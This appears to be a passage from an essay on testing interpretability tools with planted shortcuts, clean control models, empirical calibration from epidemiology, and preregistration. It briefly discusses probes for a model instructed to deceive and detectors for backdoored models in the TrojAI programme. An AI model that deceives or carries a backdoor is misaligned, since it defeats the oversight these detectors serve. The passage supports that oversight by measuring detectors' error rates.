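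| **End of a phrase** | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but erasing that information did no harm. Erasing information about broad parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is less informative because the procedure removed nearly all of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations.

In this test BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and erasing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for erasing random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when the word is hidden and not when it is visible. An unchanged output is also weak evidence that a model doesn't use the erased information, since the same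 information may be available elsewhere in the network, as Barez and colleagues point out.

Elazar and colleagues added a second control to check whether they had erased too much. They gave the erased property back as an extra input and retrained the layers after it. If accuracy recovered, they took this as evidence that losing the property was enough to explain the drop. Accuracy recovered for every property except grammatical relations.

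### How erasure can raise a false alarm

Erasure relies on the probe to find the right direction. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can find the wrong direction even when the property alone is enough to classify every example correctly.

Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If another feature also separates those examples, the probe can widen the margin by using both features.

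This could mislead the engineer. In an invented example, a model represents each X-ray with two numbers, one for the tag and one for arthritis. It diagnoses arthritis when the second number is positive and does not use the first, so it is a clean model.

| X-ray | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| **Tag, arthritis** | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| **Tag, healthy** | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| **No tag, healthy** | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
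| **No tag, arthritis** | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The first number alone identifies every tagged X-ray, with a margin of 1. Weighting both numbers equally also identifies every one and increases the margin to √2 (about 1.41), so the probe uses both. The last column shows the result of removing the probe's direction. The model can no longer distinguish a tagged patient with arthritis from an untagged healthy one. Its accuracy falls, which under the erasure test implies that it relied on the tag.

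The second control used by Elazar and colleagues, which gives the tag back as an extra input, wouldn't expose the mistake. A retrained classifier could use the tag to separate the two groups at (0, 0), so its accuracy would return to 100% and appear to confirm the false alarm.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on text classifiers they had trained on data in which the unwanted property never varied, so erasing the property should not have affected them. In an artificial task, repeated erasure eventually reduced accuracy to the 50% expected from guessing, even when the property and the label were uncorrelated in the data used for erasure. Some damage is likely in any case because repeated erasure removes so many directions, but accuracy fell sooner when the correlation was stronger, as the theory predicts. On a real dataset where the property was the presence of negative words, accuracy fell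 to chance at every level of correlation except zero.

Stopping the erasure early can be worse, because it can make the classifier more sensitive to the property the erasure was meant to remove. This happened in the artificial task, where the unwanted property was sentence length. When the correlation was fairly strong and the erasure stopped at the first drop in accuracy, changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points.

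An engineer could reduce the problem by training her probe on X-rays where the tag and arthritis are unrelated. She should also run the whole erasure procedure on a clean model, as Kumar and colleagues recommend. Sensitivity tests such as TCAV don't use erasure, and in the 2022 study TCAV didn't report planted tags in clean models. But TCAV also gets its direction from a linear classifier, so a correlated feature could make its results misleading too.

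### Which parts of a probe affect the output

When a probe's direction affects a model's output, only part of that direction may be responsible. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe that uses the activations of Gemma 2 9B to predict whether a factual statement is true. The model was instructed to deceive and had to answer "True" or "False".

They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features separately by how closely their directions matched the probe's and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the other 88 features that best matched the probe were not among the 100 to which the answer was most sensitive.

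Removing 16 features from the top of both rankings changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing 54 shared features changed 27%. Some difference between the shared and probe-only features is expected, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their effect on the answer. The difference was smaller when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only features).

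Other recent studies also find that the directions used to decode information from a model don't always control its output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) decoded the category of a concept from the activations of four language models. In Qwen3 14B, though, changing the activations along the same directions had little effect on the words the model predicted.

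A probe can also fail to show where in a network the information matters. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, scored 100% at all 32 layers, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

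## Turning controls into error rates

A failed negative control shows that a method is biased, but not how much to discount the next result. Suppose a heatmap tool assigns some importance to the hospital tag in a clean model and somewhat more in the engineer's model. She needs to know how often a clean model would score as high as hers, and she can't estimate that from one clean model. Epidemiologists address this problem with empirical calibration, which uses dozens of negative controls.

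### Judging a result against known nulls

Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, introduced the method with three drug-safety analyses. In one, they tested whether sertraline, an antidepressant, causes bleeding in the upper digestive tract. The odds ratio in US medical records was 2.2 (95% interval 1.9 to 2.5), which is very strong evidence by the usual test (p < 0.001).

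They then ran the same analysis on drugs with no known link to such bleeding in product labels, a reference book or the research literature. Of the 46 drugs with enough data, 33 appeared to cause bleeding at the 5% level, when only two or three would be expected to by chance. The typical harmless drug had an odds ratio of about 2.5, so sertraline's 2.2 was unremarkable.

To turn this comparison into a p-value, let y be the logarithm of the new estimate and s its standard error. The usual test calculates y/s, the distance from "no effect" in units of random error. Empirical calibration calculates

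z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the bias. Researchers estimate both by fitting a normal distribution to the negative controls, allowing for the random error in each one.

For sertraline, y is 0.79, s is about 0.07, μ is 0.90 and σ is 0.35. The usual test puts the result 11 standard errors above zero. The calibrated test puts it 0.3 standard deviations below the average harmless drug, and the published p-value rises to 0.71.

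Some findings remain significant after calibration. Isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, had an odds ratio of 4.0 for acute liver injury. The negative controls for that analysis had close to zero bias on average, but their estimates varied so much that 17 of 34 were significant in one direction or the other. Even with that much variation, isoniazid's calibrated p-value was 0.01.

To check the method, the researchers left out each control in turn and calibrated it against the others. Calibration reduced the number of significant controls from 17 to 2 of 34 in the isoniazid design. In the two sertraline designs, which each had 46 controls, the number fell from 33 to 5 in one and from 33 to 3 in the other.

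Collecting more data reduces s but not σ, so even a tiny bias can be statistically significant in a large study. In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, the estimates for 22 negative controls were typically wrong by only about 6%, yet ten of them were significant at a threshold of 0.00625. After calibration, none of the estimates for the controls or the eight skin diseases under study were significant.

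### Adding simulated outcomes

Researchers also need positive controls, but few drugs have side effects whose exact size is known. When a side effect is well known, doctors take precautions against it, which changes the data.

In *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies*, Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2018) therefore made positive controls out of negative ones. They compared two blood thinners, dabigatran and warfarin, neither of which causes ingrowing toenails. If n patients developed an ingrowing nail while taking dabigatran, adding n simulated cases doubles the risk. They made positive controls with 1.5, 2 and 4 times the original risk. They used a statistical model to assign the simulated cases to the kinds of patients who tend to get ingrowing nails.

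A comparison that did not adjust for differences between patients gave estimates for ingrowing nails of 0.89, 1.33, 1.75 and 3.30, when the true values were 1, 1.5, 2 and 4. The method was slightly biased even when the true value was 1, meaning no effect, and it understated large effects by more.

The researchers repeated this for about 50 negative controls in each of four studies. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but these did much worse before calibration:

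| Study | No true effect | Fourfold risk | After calibration, all effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blood thinners, unadjusted** | 47% | 22% | 98% |
| **Blood thinners, adjusted** | 88% | 84% | 94% to 96% |
| **Antidepressants, patients compared with other people** | 30% | 6% | 91% to 100% |
| **Antidepressants, patients compared with themselves** | 60% | 38% | 92% to 94% |

Calibration mostly widens the intervals. *Empirical calibration of confidence intervals*, a software guide from OHDSI, the research network that maintains the method, gives an example. In the unadjusted comparison, dabigatran seemed to reduce the risk of bleeding, with a ratio of 0.70 and an interval of 0.61 to 0.80. After calibration, the ratio was 0.73 and the interval was 0.48 to 1.11, so the apparent benefit could be entirely due to bias.

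Simulated cases reproduce only the confounding that researchers have measured. If frail patients get more ingrowing nails and the records don't show frailty, the simulated cases will be spread too evenly between frail patients and others. A forum post, *Concern about the construction of the positive controls*, adds that the procedure seems to assume outcomes are recorded without error. In *Method Validity*, Schuemie acknowledges that the procedure leaves out some effects of measurement error.

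Some researchers now make positive controls without simulated patients. *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* uses 160 negative controls and makes positive ones by shifting each finished estimate by the desired amount. This is quicker, but it assumes that the bias is the same whatever the size of the effect.

A planted shortcut is the equivalent for interpretability tools, and it is better in one respect because researchers change the network itself and then run the tool on it. This can reveal any bias that depends on how much the network relies on the shortcut. Adding 0.2 to a clean model's heatmap score would be like shifting the estimate and would not test the tool. Training models with several degrees of reliance would correspond to the 1.5-fold, twofold and fourfold risks. But planted shortcuts include only the complications that researchers thought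 of.

### Disagreement about calibration

Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen call routine use of the method premature in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016). The method assumes that the bias in the new result comes from the same normal distribution as the bias in the controls, and nobody knows how often real studies violate this assumption. In their simulations, mild violations made the test too conservative, while extreme ones produced too many false positives. Calibration also made the test much more likely to miss real effects.

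Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues reply in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* that the simulations were unrealistic. In one, every negative control had an odds ratio near 3, while the effect of interest had almost no bias. Researchers who saw such controls would abandon the analysis. However, Schuemie and colleagues concede that their leave-one-out check covers only the controls, so they have no direct evidence that the calibration is right for other effects.

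They also accept that calibration hides real effects, which they blame on the underlying analysis. In one crude comparison of two painkillers, the controls varied so widely that no estimate between 0.6 and 2.1 could be significant, however many patients the study included. When they matched the patients better, the bias nearly disappeared and calibration made little difference. The best use of the controls may therefore be to find a less biased method.

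Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, tested how much the choice of controls matters by simulating studies with an unmeasured confounder. Only 31% of the uncalibrated 95% intervals contained the true effect. Calibrating with controls that shared the confounder raised this to between 79% and 91%, but calibrating with controls that didn't share it raised it only to 36%. Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, proposes a version for controls that are only partly valid.

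The engineer's clean models likewise have to share her model's sources of bias. Otherwise, the null distribution they give will be precise but won't apply to her model.

### A heatmap tool as a hypothetical example

The following figures are hypothetical. The engineer runs a heatmap tool on many clean models, using tagged X-rays. On average the tool puts 0.30 of its attribution on the tag, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between models. On her own model it puts 0.45 there.

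The tag fills only 2% of the image. A heatmap that spread credit at random would put about 0.02 on it, so 0.45 is more than 22 times what chance would give. Compared with the clean models, it is much less impressive:

z = (0.45 − 0.30) / 0.10 = 1.5

About 7% of clean models would score at least this high, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.07. The tool highlights tags whether or not the model uses them, which could account for most of the 0.45.

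This calculation treats the mean and standard deviation as exactly known. If they were estimated from 20 clean models, the p-value would be about 0.08, and with five it would be about 0.12. The calculation also assumes a normal distribution, which may fit badly because a share of attribution can't fall below 0 or exceed 1. Ranking her model among the clean ones, as researchers do with randomised networks, avoids that assumption but needs more models to reach small p-values.

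To limit false alarms to 5%, she would have to set the threshold at about 0.46. If models that do rely on the tag average 0.50, with the same spread, the tool would detect about 64% of them. Reducing the variation in the tool's results would help more than changing the threshold. If the standard deviation between clean models were 0.05, her 0.45 would be three standard deviations above the mean, with a p-value of about 0.001.

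### Why more images don't help

The engineer might hope to strengthen her result by running the tool on more X-rays. Suppose the share of attribution on the tag has a standard deviation of 0.20 across images. With 1,000 images, the standard error of her model's average is 0.20/√1,000, or about 0.006. If she treats each image as an independent test, 0.45 is about 24 standard errors above 0.30, which looks conclusive.

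By the same calculation, two clean models with averages of 0.25 and 0.35 would differ by about 11 standard errors, although neither uses the tag. She can use many images to measure the tool's output for one network, but she wants to know whether networks that use the tag differ from networks that don't, so the strength of her evidence depends on the number of networks. In the calibration formula, adding images reduces s towards zero but leaves σ at 0.10, so z can't rise above 1.5.

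Epidemiologists face a similar problem with simulated positive controls, which inherit the bias of the negative control they are made from. For example, the three made from the negative control "ingrowing nails" all share the same bias. OHDSI therefore advises holding out a negative control together with every positive control made from it. Researchers who test an interpretability tool should likewise hold out whole networks, along with any networks fine-tuned from them.

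Cardozo and colleagues partly followed this principle by testing their Explainer Divergence Scores on 60 held-out models, but calculated accuracy over individual explanations. An accuracy of 0.80 could mean that the classifier correctly classified 80% of the explanations from every model, or all the explanations from 80% of the models. In the second case there are only 60 independent results, and the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points.

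Clean networks can differ widely in how often they cause false alarms. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a US research programme in which several teams built detectors for backdoored models. Each round included 50 to 252 clean models. In most rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models were misjudged by the detectors at least half the time. A test that happened to include few of these models would make a detector look much better than it is. The report calls these models candidates for "natural vulnerabilities", so some of the false alarms may reflect real weaknesses that nobody planted.

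### What a positive report is worth

Suppose, again hypothetically, that a tool finds 48 of 60 planted defects and raises 9 false alarms in 60 clean models. Its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 15%. The engineer wants a different number, the probability that her model has the defect given that the tool reports it. This is the tool's positive predictive value:

predictive value = (d × b) / (d × b + a × (1 − b))

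where d is the detection rate, a is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate, the share of models like hers that have the defect.

If b is 5%, then 50 of every 1,000 models have the defect and the tool reports 40 of them. It also reports about 142 of the 950 clean models. Only 40 of about 182 positive reports are right, or 22%. The result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Models with the defect | Positive reports that are right | Models with the defect after a negative report |
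|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 5% | 0.2% |
| **5%** | 22% | 1.2% |
| **20%** | 57% | 6% |
| **50%** | 84% | 19% |

The last row describes the test, where half the models were faulty. A developer who reported that 84% of the tool's positive reports were right would be accurate about the test but would mislead most users. A 22% chance that a positive report is right can still justify a closer look, especially if the next step takes little work, such as adding the tag to some X-rays and rerunning the model.

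Nobody knows the base rate b for most shortcuts, so developers should publish d and a and let users try several values of b. The detection rate d may also differ for defects that nobody planted.

The calibrated p-value also has to be combined with a base rate. In the heatmap example, a score of 0.45 is about 2.7 times as likely from a model that relies on the tag as from a clean one. With a base rate of 5%, the probability that the engineer's model relies on the tag is about one in eight. Someone who misread the p-value of 0.07 as a 7% chance that the model was clean would put that probability at 93%.

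Researchers also tend to assume the false-alarm rate when they could measure it. Suppose a tool picks the planted feature from 100 candidates 90% of the time when the model relies on it. If the tool would pick that feature in only 1% of clean models, picking it favours reliance by 90 to 1. But if it picks the feature in 10% of clean models, perhaps because the feature is conspicuous, the ratio is only 9 to 1. *Phantom Evidence* recommends reporting the effective number of options, which is 1 divided by the measured false-alarm rate. In the second case that is 10, even though there are 100 candidates.

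### How many clean models are enough

The rates in the hypothetical test are uncertain because they come from only 60 models of each kind. A 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 8% to 26%. With a detection rate of 80% and a base rate of 5%, the predictive value could range from about 14% to 34%.

A tool that raises no false alarms on 60 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 5%. If the true rate is a, the probability of no false alarms is (1 − a)⁶⁰, which equals 5% when a is 4.9%. (Dividing 3 by the number of models approximates this upper limit.) If 5% of models had the defect, fewer than half of the positive reports from a tool with a 4.9% false-alarm rate would be right.

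| Clean models tested, no false alarms | Highest false-alarm rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| **5** | 45% |
| **30** | 10% |
| **60** | 5% |
| **300** | 1% |

Adebayo and colleagues trained five models per condition in their 2022 study, which was enough to compare average heatmaps but not to establish a low false-alarm rate. A tool with an 80% detection rate would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.5% for 90% of its positive reports to be right at a 5% base rate. Confirming this would take about 640 clean models with no false alarms.

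Fitting a distribution to the clean models' scores requires fewer models than counting how many cross the threshold, because it uses how high each one scored. Schuemie suggests 50 to 100 negative controls as a rule of thumb, and the 2018 study found that 30 might be enough. But a claim that one clean model in 200 would cross the threshold then depends on the shape of the fitted distribution's tail, where there may be no data.

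### Fixing the rules before seeing the results

These calculations assume that the results didn't influence the choice of threshold or controls. In the heatmap example, suppose the engineer decides that the clean models with the highest scores must have been faulty, and drops the top tenth. The mean falls to about 0.28 and the standard deviation to about 0.08. Her own model's p-value falls from 0.07 to about 0.02, although her model hasn't changed.

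Sometimes there is a good reason to exclude a control. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues tried removing six drugs from their controls because doctors prescribe them for ulcers or anaemia, conditions that could be related to bleeding. The average bias fell from 0.90 to 0.76. They still argued for keeping such drugs, because researchers can't know every bias that affects the drug of interest. The decision is easier with clean models, because researchers can use the spurious score to decide which ones qualify before running the tool on them.

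Researchers should also choose the threshold on one set of models and measure the error rates on another. A threshold chosen to best separate 20 faulty models from 20 clean ones will partly fit chance features of those 40 models, and will do worse on new ones.

Several recent interpretability studies have written down their rules in advance:

- *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), on which rules language models keep during pretraining, recorded its measures, thresholds and predictions before the data existed or anyone had read it. It also listed results that would count against its hypotheses, and two of the seven that applied came true. Its researchers set aside three further training runs for replication without looking at them.
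- *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis as preregistered, exploratory or a pilot. One preregistered gain of 6.4 percentage points fell below the required 8.25, so the study reports it as unclear.
- *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) extended a pilot on 40 neurons to 400, after ruling out exclusions and later changes to the scoring.

A plan should also check that the test can detect an effect when one exists. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends running a series of positive controls and calculating the chance of detecting an effect before using computing time on the main experiment. In one of its cases, a measure found no effect at a position where it couldn't detect the positive control either. The study demonstrates each type of failure on only one or two of its four models.

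No interpretability study found so far does all of this: test a tool on enough confirmed faulty and clean models, count each model once, compare new results with the spread among clean models, and fix the rules beforehand. TrojAI has enough models and counts each one once, but its detectors only had to judge whether a model was poisoned. Cardozo and colleagues had enough clean models but didn't report a separate false-alarm rate for each tool. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares results with 100 null models, but these are randomised networks, and its experiments include no planted defect, so they can't give a detection rate.

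The compute needed to train controls is unlikely to be the main obstacle for small image classifiers, since Cardozo and colleagues trained 200 for each mark. It is a bigger problem for large language models, although fine-tuning takes less compute than training from scratch. For AuditBench, fine-tuning a matching set of controls on harmless data would have taken roughly as much compute as training the 56 altered models.
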